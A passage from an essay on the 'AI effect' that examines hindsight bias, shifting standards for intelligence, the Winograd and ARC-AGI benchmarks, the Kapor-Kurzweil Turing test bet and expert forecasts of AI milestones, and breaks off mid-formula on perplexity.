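The reaction may depend on how capable the machine is. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes experiments in which people saw a robot dance and show emotion. Participants afterwards thought of people as less human if the robot's other abilities were about equal to a person's, but as more human if those abilities were far beyond a person's. Perhaps it is easier to set people apart from a machine that is obviously very different.

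### Knowing how it turned out

People also find it hard to remember how uncertain an outcome was before it happened. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper. He gave students a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average. Students who were told that the British had won put it at about 57 per cent when asked how likely it had been from the facts in the account. Other groups were told that the war had ended differently, and each tended to rate the outcome it was given as more likely. In later experiments, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the result, but they could not ignore it.

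People misremember their own forecasts in the same way. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. When Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth later asked them to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A 2004 review by Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

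None of this research was about AI, but some comments on AI fit it well, such as Dreyfus's claim after Deep Blue's victory that everybody had known computers would eventually win at chess. A milestone looks like less of an advance if it seems to have been certain all along. But hindsight cannot explain the whole AI effect, because people can expect an achievement and still think it takes intelligence, as they do when a brilliant student passes an exam.

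### Success moves to other fields

A success can stop counting as AI even if no one thinks less of it. O'Toole gives the example of symbolic mathematics. Factorising polynomials and finding integrals were early goals of AI, but researchers made such good progress that these problems became part of the study of algorithms instead. Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, thought this happened whenever a project made a useful discovery. The work soon became a new speciality with its own name, and outsiders wondered why AI itself was making so little progress. If solved problems keep leaving the field, those that remain will be mostly unsolved, however good the researchers are.

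By 2002 it was a common complaint that AI's successes went unrecognised. In an interview, *Lord of the Robots* (MIT Technology Review, April 2002), Brooks called it a "stupid myth" that AI had failed. He said AI systems chose the gates where aeroplanes parked, adjusted fuel injection in cars and controlled opponents in video games, but people did not notice them. *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (Prospect, May 2002) observed that AI research seemed to have achieved very little, although much of it had produced useful and widespread technology.

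Brooks's examples make the field's record look good partly because he applied the term "AI" generously. An engineer who tuned fuel injection might have called it control engineering from the start. But businesses had a reason to avoid the term even when it was accurate, because many of the companies that sold AI in the 1980s had failed. A business that wanted customers could describe what its software did without mentioning AI. Phillips's 1999 MIT thesis on AI start-ups was titled *If It Works, It's Not AI*. The consultancy Stottler Henke later remarked that many marketing people left out the term even when their products relied on AI techniques. According to Wikipedia, a Pittsburgh newspaper reported in 2006 that some people thought even the word "robotics" could hurt a company's chances of getting funding.

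Absorption is the best documented of these explanations, since anyone can check what a technique used to be called and where researchers now publish work on it. It accounts for Hofstadter's wording of Tesler's remark and for McCorduck's odd paradox. But it does not account for the chorus of critics she describes, because a chess program still plays chess after it is reclassified under another field, and critics can still call that thinking.

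Another, simpler cause of AI's poor reputation was that people had expected too much. Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, wrote that people had labelled AI a failure because it had not lived up to grandiose promises. Tim Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, described how early successes with expert systems led to a boom with unrealistic expectations, followed by a bust. Both accounts explain the disappointment without assuming that people discounted what AI had achieved. A single milestone can disappoint for the same reason. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Deep Blue obviously had not, so it was bound to look small by comparison.

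### Who gains from the next problem?

Researchers need unsolved problems, because they are unlikely to win a grant if they say the main question is settled. A journal that asks for the great challenges of the next fifty years will not print a list of past successes, and funders want their money to make a difference. All of them therefore have a reason to treat the last milestone as finished and the next one as the real test.

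The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because a researcher who moves on to a new problem may simply find it more interesting. The incentive also has limits, since a problem has to look difficult enough to be worth funding, but not hopeless. In the April 2002 interview, Brooks said that no vision system could look at a table and name a mobile phone, a small clock and a piece of sushi, and that he doubted anyone could get funding to work on this because it was so far off.

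Competitors can have a more obvious interest in denying that a milestone has been reached. IBM stood to gain from disputing Microsoft's claim to have equalled human transcribers, but it also had the better measurement. Companies gain at least as much from exaggerating their own milestones, so commercial interest can make milestones look larger as well as smaller.

### How many people changed their minds?

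Most accounts of the AI effect quote one person saying before a success that a task needed intelligence and a different person saying afterwards that it did not, which does not show that anyone changed their mind. Suppose that 60 out of 100 experts believe chess requires thought and 40 do not, and that they all keep their opinions after a machine wins. If a journalist quotes one of the 60 before the match and one of the 40 after it, experts in general will seem to have changed their minds. McCorduck's account of critics who denied that a program was thinking has this weakness, because she did not say that those same critics had earlier held that its task required thought.

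Chess had critics of this kind from the beginning. According to Gonçalves, Turing was happy to use machine chess as a first test of machine intelligence until 1949, when his critics dismissed it as unimpressive because it was bound by rules. At the time, no machine could play a decent game. Most of the well-known sceptics of 1997 had also made up their minds before Deep Blue won, with Kasparov the clearest exception.

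Creativity is a more recent case, and we can use published definitions to check who changed their criteria. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) reviews the arguments over whether AI can be creative. In 2010, the philosopher Berys Gaut required creative work to be intentional, so a person who knocks over some paints and happens to make a beautiful picture on a canvas has not been creative. Gaut set this condition long before AI could produce impressive pictures, so it was not added in response to them.

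The psychologist Mark Runco did change the definition. In 2012 Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out what psychologists call the standard definition of creativity, which requires only that something be original and effective. In 2023 Runco proposed adding intention and classed what machines produce as "pseudo-creativity". He may have taken intention for granted when only people were being creative. But without the 2012 definition, his objection would look the same as Gaut's.

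Surveys often cannot distinguish the two. *Designing Participatory AI* (2023) asked creative professionals about generative AI. Some said that creativity requires intention or sentience, while another asked why an AI should not count as creative if its results did. The researchers had no answers from the same people before such systems existed. To measure the AI effect properly, they would have had to ask people whether a task takes intelligence before a machine succeeded at it, then ask them again afterward. Ideally they would also question a second group who had not heard of the success, since opinions can change for other reasons.

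Unlike Runco, Pearson and colleagues want to drop intention from the definition of creativity, because they believe that AI lacks intentions but still find its work creative. They also searched books and online news up to 2022 and found that the phrase "creative AI" had become much more common, with a sharp rise in books from about 2017. They acknowledge that some writers who used it may have been denying that AI is creative. Writers were also mentioning AI more often in general, so the phrase could have become more common even if the share of people who thought AI creative stayed the same.

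The name "AI" has also recovered. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, companies have put it on products from telephones to toothbrushes, including some that use much older methods. In March 2024 two American investment advisers agreed to pay $400,000 in penalties after the Securities and Exchange Commission accused them of falsely claiming to use AI. In the 1990s a company was more likely to hide its use of AI than to falsely claim it. Techniques absorbed into other fields have therefore not always stopped being called AI, and the older pattern may have had as much to do with the field's bad reputation as with success.

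McCorduck came to think that the resistance was fading. In a piece for the website Edge, she wrote that the question of whether machines think had burned for decades "until the answer was, Of course". She thought the question had mattered most to a generation of Western intellectuals who took their identity from their intelligence and had since grown old. Given the arguments about language models, she seems to have been too optimistic, but she was right that the resistance was never universal.

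Some people have raised their estimate of AI because of a milestone. Hofstadter did so when machines began to write. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did so largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he said that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel took the proofs as evidence of what machines would do next, rather than deciding that proving theorems was only a kind of calculation, as many people had decided about chess.

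## When is it right to raise the standard?

People are right to raise the standard when they learn from a success that a machine can do the task without the ability they wanted to test, but not merely because a machine succeeded. Patel took the proofs of 2026 as evidence of wider abilities, while most specialists had refused to take success at chess as such evidence. Both judgements may be correct if a machine without those abilities was likely to succeed at chess but unlikely to produce the proofs.

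### A milestone as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. Let A be the claim that a machine has some wider ability, and let S be its success at a task. Then

P(A | S) = P(S | A) × P(A) / [P(S | A) × P(A) + P(S | not A) × P(not A)].

Suppose that before a chess match an observer gives a machine a 10 per cent chance of having general intelligence. The observer thinks that it would win with probability 0.9 if it had general intelligence and 0.05 if it did not. (All these numbers are only illustrations.) If the machine wins, the probability that it has general intelligence rises to

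0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.135 = 0.67.

The observer then looks inside the machine and finds a method that needs no general intelligence but wins 80 per cent of the time. Replacing 0.05 with 0.8 gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72), or 0.11, so the win is almost worthless as evidence.

The observer is right to change the number after seeing the result, though it can look like cheating, because the original 0.05 was an average over two possibilities. Suppose the observer had thought there was a 1 in 16 chance that such a shortcut existed, and that without it a machine lacking general intelligence would never win. The chance of such a machine winning was then one-sixteenth of 0.8, or 0.05. Once the observer knows that the shortcut exists, the correct figure is 0.8.

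With the same numbers, an observer who has seen the win but not yet looked inside should expect to find a shortcut with probability 0.375. Finding one would lower the probability of general intelligence to 0.11, and finding none would raise it to 1. The weighted average is 0.67, which is the observer's probability before looking. A critic who is sure in advance of finding a shortcut should therefore have used 0.8 from the beginning, and should have said before the match that a win would mean little. McCarthy came close to this in 1989 with his complaints about brute force.

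A critic can abuse this step by raising the standard after every success without examining how the machine succeeded. The critic then argues that the task never needed intelligence, because a machine did it and machines are not intelligent. This assumes the conclusion and makes the critic almost impossible to persuade. If the critic always changes 0.05 to 0.8 afterwards, five independent successes at different tasks raise the probability only from 10 to 17 per cent. Someone who has been wrong about five tasks should also be less confident about the sixth, and should say so before a machine attempts it. If the critic started with 0.3 instead of 0.05, for example, the sixth success would raise a 10 per cent probability to 25 per cent.

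### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he hoped no machine could pass without common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells its history. Davis, who had reviewed Hofstadter's chess forecast in 1996, wrote most of the test's questions.

The test takes its name from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. Readers make the switch without noticing, apparently because they know why a council might refuse a permit.

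A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like this, differing in only a word or two. The examiner picks one sentence of the pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the most recent noun, gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it does no better than guessing. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve from word associations. For example, they rejected a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because it is going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

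Levesque thought this would be a better test than Turing's because it was trivial to mark and hard to game. A program that guessed would score 50 per cent, while people scored about 95.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six entries in the only competition, on 60 related pronoun questions | 58% |
| 2018 | First system to beat chance on the original collection | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | Language model by Vid Kocijan and colleagues | 72.5% |
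| November 2019 | Language model with further training on similar questions | 90.1% |

The 2018 figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Most of the 2016 entries relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only the questions their builders had already seen. The later systems learned from enormous amounts of text.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that machines had beaten the test but had not shown common sense. One reason was that some questions were easier than their writers had thought. Other researchers found that word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard collection. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the reader has to decide which needs repairing. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so word associations point to the right answer. But this flaw cannot explain much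 of the final score. Even if the best system got all 37 right, it must still have answered about 89 per cent of the others correctly.

An experiment by Elazar and colleagues was more damaging. When they changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring to remove several possible shortcuts, existing models performed significantly worse. They attributed the earlier, higher scores to lenient scoring, remaining clues in the questions and knowledge that had leaked from the training text. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for their choice. And a few hundred sentences could cover only a small part of what people know about the world.

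Other people had raised the creators' main objection years before, so the creators were not simply making excuses for a lost test. In February 2011, Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without solving the problem of understanding. Two months later, the language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5 per cent.

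That conclusion is about what the 2019 scores proved. The same paper's list of things language models could not do dates from 2022 and is no longer a good guide to their abilities. A model could score 90 per cent on this test without common sense, so if the models of 2026 have common sense, the evidence is the range of things they can do.

### Is the intelligence the machine's or its builders'?

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought that every test of a particular skill had the same problem as the Winograd test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he considered an engineer who works out how to solve one kind of puzzle and writes the solution as a program. Even if the program does very well, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's".

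He used this to explain why McCorduck's critics kept saying "that's not thinking". Nobody is born knowing chess, so people who play it well must have learned it with abilities they can also use for other things. Chess skill is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a person. A machine can acquire the skill in other ways, so the same inference fails for machines. In terms of Bayes' rule, a person without general ability is unlikely to play chess well, but a machine without it may be likely to.

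Chollet extended the argument to programs that learn. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, with a good move for each, and treat any new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough examples it could play extremely well, but it would have almost no ability to deal with anything really new. Developers can therefore produce skill with data as well as with built-in knowledge. His example was OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of the public getting access to it, less skilled players found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after allowing for what it already knew and how much practice it had.

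The best reply is that builders cannot put knowledge they lack into a machine. Nobody taught AlphaZero how to judge a position, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic knew the 3-SAT algorithms their models found in 2026. Chollet could answer that engineers still designed the training that produced these results. But Kasparov had coaches and books, as Dennett pointed out, and people still credit him with his moves. Chollet himself located intelligence in a process that can solve many kinds of previously unknown problems. If a trained system can do that, the process is at least partly in the machine.

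He allowed for this in 2019, when he accepted that a machine that learns may be intelligent. His argument is therefore very strong against Deep Blue, weaker against AlphaZero, which mastered only games whose rules it was given, and weakest against a system that solves many problems its builders could not. To use the argument against such a system, a critic has to show that the problems were not really new to it.

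### Chollet's own test, and its replacements

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) so that every puzzle would be new. Each one gives about three examples of a coloured grid before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and gets three attempts to draw the result for another grid. In one puzzle, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle, and in another the solver has to find the shape that appears most often. The puzzles need no language or facts about the world, only ideas close to those Chollet thought people are born with, such as objects, small numbers and basic geometry. He published 400 puzzles for practice and 400 for testing, and kept another 200 private.

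Chollet predicted that a program that matched people on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and compared it to Newell's hopes for chess in 1973, which had failed. He also listed the test's weaknesses, including that nobody had shown that a good score predicted anything else. He said he would keep adding puzzles.

For five years, the test remained hard for AI systems. According to a history by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, the winning contest entries solved 20 per cent of the private puzzles in 2020, 30 per cent in 2023 and 53 per cent in 2024. Language models did much worse, and GPT-4o reached only 5 per cent. Then, in December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 per cent at about $26 a puzzle, and 87.5 per cent at about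 $4,560 a puzzle. Paying a person to solve the puzzles cost about $5 each. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the practice puzzles, and nobody knew how much this had helped.

ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough but said o3 did not have artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some very easy puzzles. It announced a harder second version of its test, on which it expected o3 to score under 30 per cent and a smart person over 95. It also said that AGI would have arrived when nobody could create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

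| Version | Launched | Early result | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024), 98.5% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% at $0.20 a puzzle (best contest entry, 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.26% | 99.9% for about $19,000 in all (September 2026), 100% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-4 | Planned for early 2027 | — | — |

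The latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 contest winner relied heavily on artificial training puzzles, and Chollet had warned about skill gained this way. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a year later the best contest entry scored 91.25 per cent and four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the main prize. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored about 36 per cent on the public ranking, so a score at that level is weak evidence of general ability.

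The third version replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and use what it has learned on harder levels. At the launch on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported that people scored 100 per cent and the best AI scored 0.26 per cent. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that model's score of 7.8 per cent "scandalous". Less than two months later, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, almost completed the test.

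Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent, for about $26,000, with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. With a harness that also preserved the model's earlier reasoning, Astra scored 99.9 per cent and cost less. OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with that harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize now reports both results. It defends the standard harness on the grounds that the harness treats every company's model alike and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it.

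Astra also learned quickly. In one set of runs it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. If anything, the comparison favoured people, because it left out those who had failed to finish a level. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, and acknowledged that it had not.

Builders of contest entries still deserve some of the credit. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored about 76 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 ranking using an openly available language model. Its agents tested guesses about each game and saved the confirmed rules in files. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary design and training choices. This only partly supports Chollet's point about engineers, because Frieder did not train the model on the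 test games and the agents had to discover the rules themselves.

The low scores at each launch are less informative than they seem, because the designers looked for tasks that people could do and machines could not, which almost guaranteed a large gap. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, the foundation's president, Gregory Kamradt, described building tricky puzzle games as one way to prove that AI is not yet as smart as people. How long each version lasted is better evidence. A system passed 85 per cent on the first after five years, on the second within 15 months and on the third after little more than five months. By the foundation's own 2024 rule, machines are getting closer to AGI.

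### Three questions for a critic

Three questions help distinguish a correction from an evasion. Is the objection based on a fact that people learned from the success? Would it count equally against a person? Is it clear what would meet the new standard? Answering these questions doesn't require guessing the critic's motives. They apply only to people who have changed their standard, which excludes Searle. His demand for consciousness fails the last question, but he made it long before Deep Blue won.

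The second question concerns the reason for discounting a score, so it doesn't rule out Chollet's argument, even though he treats chess skill differently in people and machines. Examiners also discount the score of a student who has seen the answers, and nobody would say that a person who could play brilliant chess but learn nothing else had general intelligence.

| Change of standard | Cites a fact learned from the success? | Counts equally against a person? | Says what would meet it? |
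|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter on chess, 1996 | Yes: strong play without general intelligence | Yes | Partly: music or literature of artistic quality |
| Kasparov on chess, 2010 | No: the machine's speed was known before the match | No | No |
| Winograd schemas, 2022 | Yes: scores fell when researchers removed shortcuts | Mostly | No |
| ARC-AGI-1 to 2 | Yes: o3 failed easy puzzles | Mostly | Yes: 85%, at low cost |
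| ARC-AGI-3 to 4 | Partly | Unclear | Not yet |

For chess, whether it was right to raise the standard depends on the critic. Hofstadter raised it to correct his earlier view, and he later accepted what the new standard implied when machines began to write. Kasparov complained that Deep Blue examined an enormous number of positions, but a person who could do that in three minutes would amaze everyone. He also named no achievement that would change his mind.

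The objections to the Winograd scores hold up on the first question. On the second, leaked answers would count against anyone, but people probably use word associations too when they read. The test should be whether they can still answer when those associations mislead them. The objections are weak on the third question, because researchers had produced more than 150 benchmarks for common sense by 2022, but Kocijan and colleagues did not say what score on which of them would be enough.

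The first change to ARC was mostly a correction. Besides citing o3's failures, ARC Prize pointed out that simple programs that tried one combination of operations after another could already solve up to half of the original puzzles. It had also been working on the second version since 2022, so it didn't invent the new test to dismiss o3's success. The high cost is a less convincing objection, since an expensive expert is no less intelligent than a cheap one, though cost matters to anyone choosing between a person and a machine. The second question also supports OpenAI's complaint about the harness, because a person who forgot every thought between moves, apart from a few notes, would play badly too.

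The planned fourth version is harder to defend. ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score on the third would not prove AGI, so it has not broken a promise. But two of its reasons, that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, were known before any machine played them. According to Faisal, the fourth version will test whether machines can invent new ideas. Most people rarely do that, and a test that most people would fail could not show that machines fall short of ordinary human intelligence. If the new tasks are easy for ordinary people, they will fit the 2024 rule. Otherwise the foundation will have replaced its standard with a higher one and should say so.

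### Lowering the standard

The opposite error is to substitute an easier task and claim that a machine has reached the original milestone. In terms of Bayes' rule, this means underestimating how likely a machine without the wider ability was to succeed at the easier task.

McCarthy (1998), in *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, complained that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing discoveries had led many people to "mistakenly redefine AI". Some of the new definitions had people do parts of the task that a human-level program should do itself. For example, the expert system MYCIN relied on its users' common sense. In a later version, *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he described the mistake as settling for a "bounded informatic situation", in which somebody has decided beforehand which facts matter. He thought such definitions held back progress, especially by students.

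He was right about the definitions but probably too pessimistic about their effects. The ImageNet competition was bounded in the same way, but the methods that won it spread to speech, games and many other areas. Narrow tasks do no harm as long as nobody mistakes them for the wider goal.

In 2014 the organisers of a Turing test contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, after it convinced a third of the judges that it was human. It claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges could blame its ignorance on age and its odd replies on poor English. Levesque cited such contests as a reason to replace the test. OpenAI Five also met a reduced standard, because it played a version of Dota 2 with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Some claims that machines matched people at transcription relied on comparisons with hurried transcribers, and some similar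 claims about reading relied on only one of two scores.

The same three questions, with small changes, apply to lowering a standard. There should be a reason other than the machine's failure, people should get the same allowance, and whoever announces the success should name the easier task. Lampson met these conditions in 2003 when he said in advance that an automatic programmer would be allowed to produce programs that ran ten times slower. Reddy did not meet them when he counted a much easier off-road race as settling the problem of the accident-avoiding car.

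## Can a milestone be defined so that later judges agree?

Later judges can usually agree on whether a machine succeeded if somebody fixed the task, the conditions and the judge in advance. They may still disagree about what the success proves. Bets and forecasting questions are good for studying this because somebody eventually has to declare a winner.

### The Kapor and Kurzweil bet

In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Mitchell Kapor predicts that no computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Ray Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

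In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that a computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person. He thought people's understanding depends on their bodies, emotions and experience, which a machine lacks. He could picture a computer winning *Jeopardy!*, as Watson did nine years later, but not one with real imagination. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil answered that scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain, which would let programs think like people. Language models weren't built that way, but the bet doesn't depend on the method.

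Turing did not specify how long the questioning should last or how expert the judges should be. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules he and Kapor agreed on. Kapor, Kurzweil and a third person they choose together, or their substitutes, form a committee that runs the test. The committee appoints three judges and three people to compete against the computer. Each judge exchanges text messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The candidates may invent their life stories.

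Each judge then labels every candidate as human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

This is far more demanding than Gray's five minutes and 30 per cent, or the short conversations in which GPT-4.5 did well in 2025. It may even be too demanding, because a perfect imitation of a person could fail by bad luck. At least two of the four candidates always meet the ranking condition, so a perfect imitation would meet it at least half the time.

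The rules also do not specify how many trials the computer must pass. Each session consists of at least three trials, each with a new set of interviews. Suppose a computer has a 40 per cent chance of passing any one trial. It then has a 78 per cent chance of passing at least one of three, a 35 per cent chance of passing at least two and a 6 per cent chance of passing all three. The committee would have to choose one of these thresholds, preferably before it saw the results.

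Kapor and Kurzweil can change the rules by mutual agreement if they find them inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. If one of them is unavailable, the committee can make changes. The clause about Turing's aim is the most open to dispute, because it allows an argument about what the test is for.

The bet was still open in December 2026, and nobody seems to have held an official session. When the organisers of the London contest announced in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil had a reason to agree, but he published a transcript showing its poor answers and predicted a long series of dubious claims.

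In September 2025, forecasters on the public site Metaculus gave him an 85 per cent chance of winning the bet (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). On a similar Metaculus question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median forecast for success was April 2029, with a one-in-four chance of no success before December 2033. This implies a chance of a little over 50 per cent by the end of 2029. The forecasts may differ partly because different people made them, but forecasters may also have thought the bet's rules easier to satisfy.

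### When experts expected particular milestones

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, within a year, build a system to do it, even if it chose not to. The table lists seven of the tasks in shortened form, with the date by which the researchers thought each had an even chance of being feasible.

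| Task | Median date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program beat leading professionals in 2019, though not in that tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes shop employee | 2022 | Robots fold laundry, but none seems to have matched an employee's speed |
| Transcribe varied accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | Depends on the noise and the accents |
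| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Met by about 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2034 | Not known to have been met |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2050 | Met in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, including choosing what to prove | 2060 | Major proofs, but of questions people had posed |

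The researchers' predictions were nearly right for poker, about three years too late for essays, and too early for laundry. Their worst error was in mathematics, where the median prediction was about 25 years too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam questions, on which the best student had scored 90.

Whether AI has met several of the milestones depends on a few words in their definitions. The best Go programs had already beaten Lee Sedol when the survey took place, so Grace and colleagues limited the number of practice games. The limit made the task a test of efficient learning, much as Chollet later recommended. In the theorem task, the phrase "including choosing what to prove" might have looked minor in 2016, but it now allows a careful judge to say that AI has not met the milestone, despite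 the major proofs of 2026. Plagiarism detectors looked for copied passages in 2016, but many now also try to identify text written by AI, so an essay might pass the kind of detector the researchers had in mind but fail a current one.

The definition of "feasible" also makes forecasts hard to judge. A task becomes feasible when a laboratory *could* do it within a year, so a successful demonstration shows only the latest date the task could have become feasible. If no laboratory tries, nobody can tell whether the forecast was right.

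Broader questions were even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 45 years away. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the median was about 120 years away. The two questions describe almost the same event, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. In their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the dates were 2047 and 2116, nearly 70 years apart.

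Baobao Zhang and colleagues used a more exact definition when they surveyed 296 researchers in late 2019. Machines would have to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2060, and expected several of the nearer milestones sooner than respondents in 2016 had. Nobody has a list of all economically relevant tasks or a rule for where one task ends and the next begins, so the 90 per cent threshold is less precise than it looks.

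### Four conditions for a general system

Forecasters have tried to define general AI more concretely by combining several tests. A well-known question, which opened in 2020 on the same site as the one about Kurzweil's bet, asks when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI. One system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver prize in the Loebner competition, an annual chatbot contest
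- score at least 90 per cent on a difficult version of the Winograd schemas
- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified enough to, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or describe its progress in the game. This excludes four separate programs packaged together, and was a sensible way to require a general system instead of another Deep Blue.

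The individual conditions, though, have become hard to apply. The Loebner competition has not taken place since 2019. GPT-4 beat 89 per cent of students on SAT mathematics in 2023, but training data drawn from much of the web probably includes far more than ten exams, and developers seldom publish enough about it for anyone to check. When the question opened, forecasters could reasonably assume that developers would choose a small set of training examples.

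The video game creates a different problem, because companies have little commercial reason to teach a language model to play a game from 1984. A system might have the necessary ability for years before anyone tests it. A compound question can't resolve until every condition has been shown to be met, so the least interesting condition may delay the result.

### The llama's tail

A bet by the blogger Scott Alexander shows that numerical terms don't always prevent a dispute. In June 2022 he bet a reader called Vitor that by June 2025 an image generator could draw scenes that combined several objects in the right way. They agreed on five descriptions, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. A program would have ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if it got at least one picture right for at least three of the five descriptions.

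Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Google did not let that version draw people, so he had replaced the people in the descriptions with robots. Readers objected to the substitution and questioned whether the pictures got details such as the llama's bell right. Alexander withdrew his claim. In July 2025 he claimed victory again, after an OpenAI model drew all five scenes correctly.

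The bet was hard to judge because people could disagree about ordinary words such as "child" and "on its tail", and because it had no independent judge to decide whether a picture was right. The five descriptions, the ten attempts and the date left nothing to argue about. A rule about substitutions would have settled the argument about robots. But no list of rules could cover every way a picture might get the bell wrong, so the bet also needed a judge.

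The change from people to robots also shows that a breach of the terms can be irrelevant to the ability being tested. Alexander wanted to know whether a program could put the right objects in the right relationships, and a robot on a llama tests this as well as a child on one. He was still right to withdraw, because if harmless exceptions are allowed after the result, somebody has to decide which ones are harmless.

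### A yardstick instead of a milestone

A score calculated by a formula avoids arguments between judges. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use such a score to compare their models and set common safety limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he recommended perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next were p₁ to pₙ, then

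log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / N.

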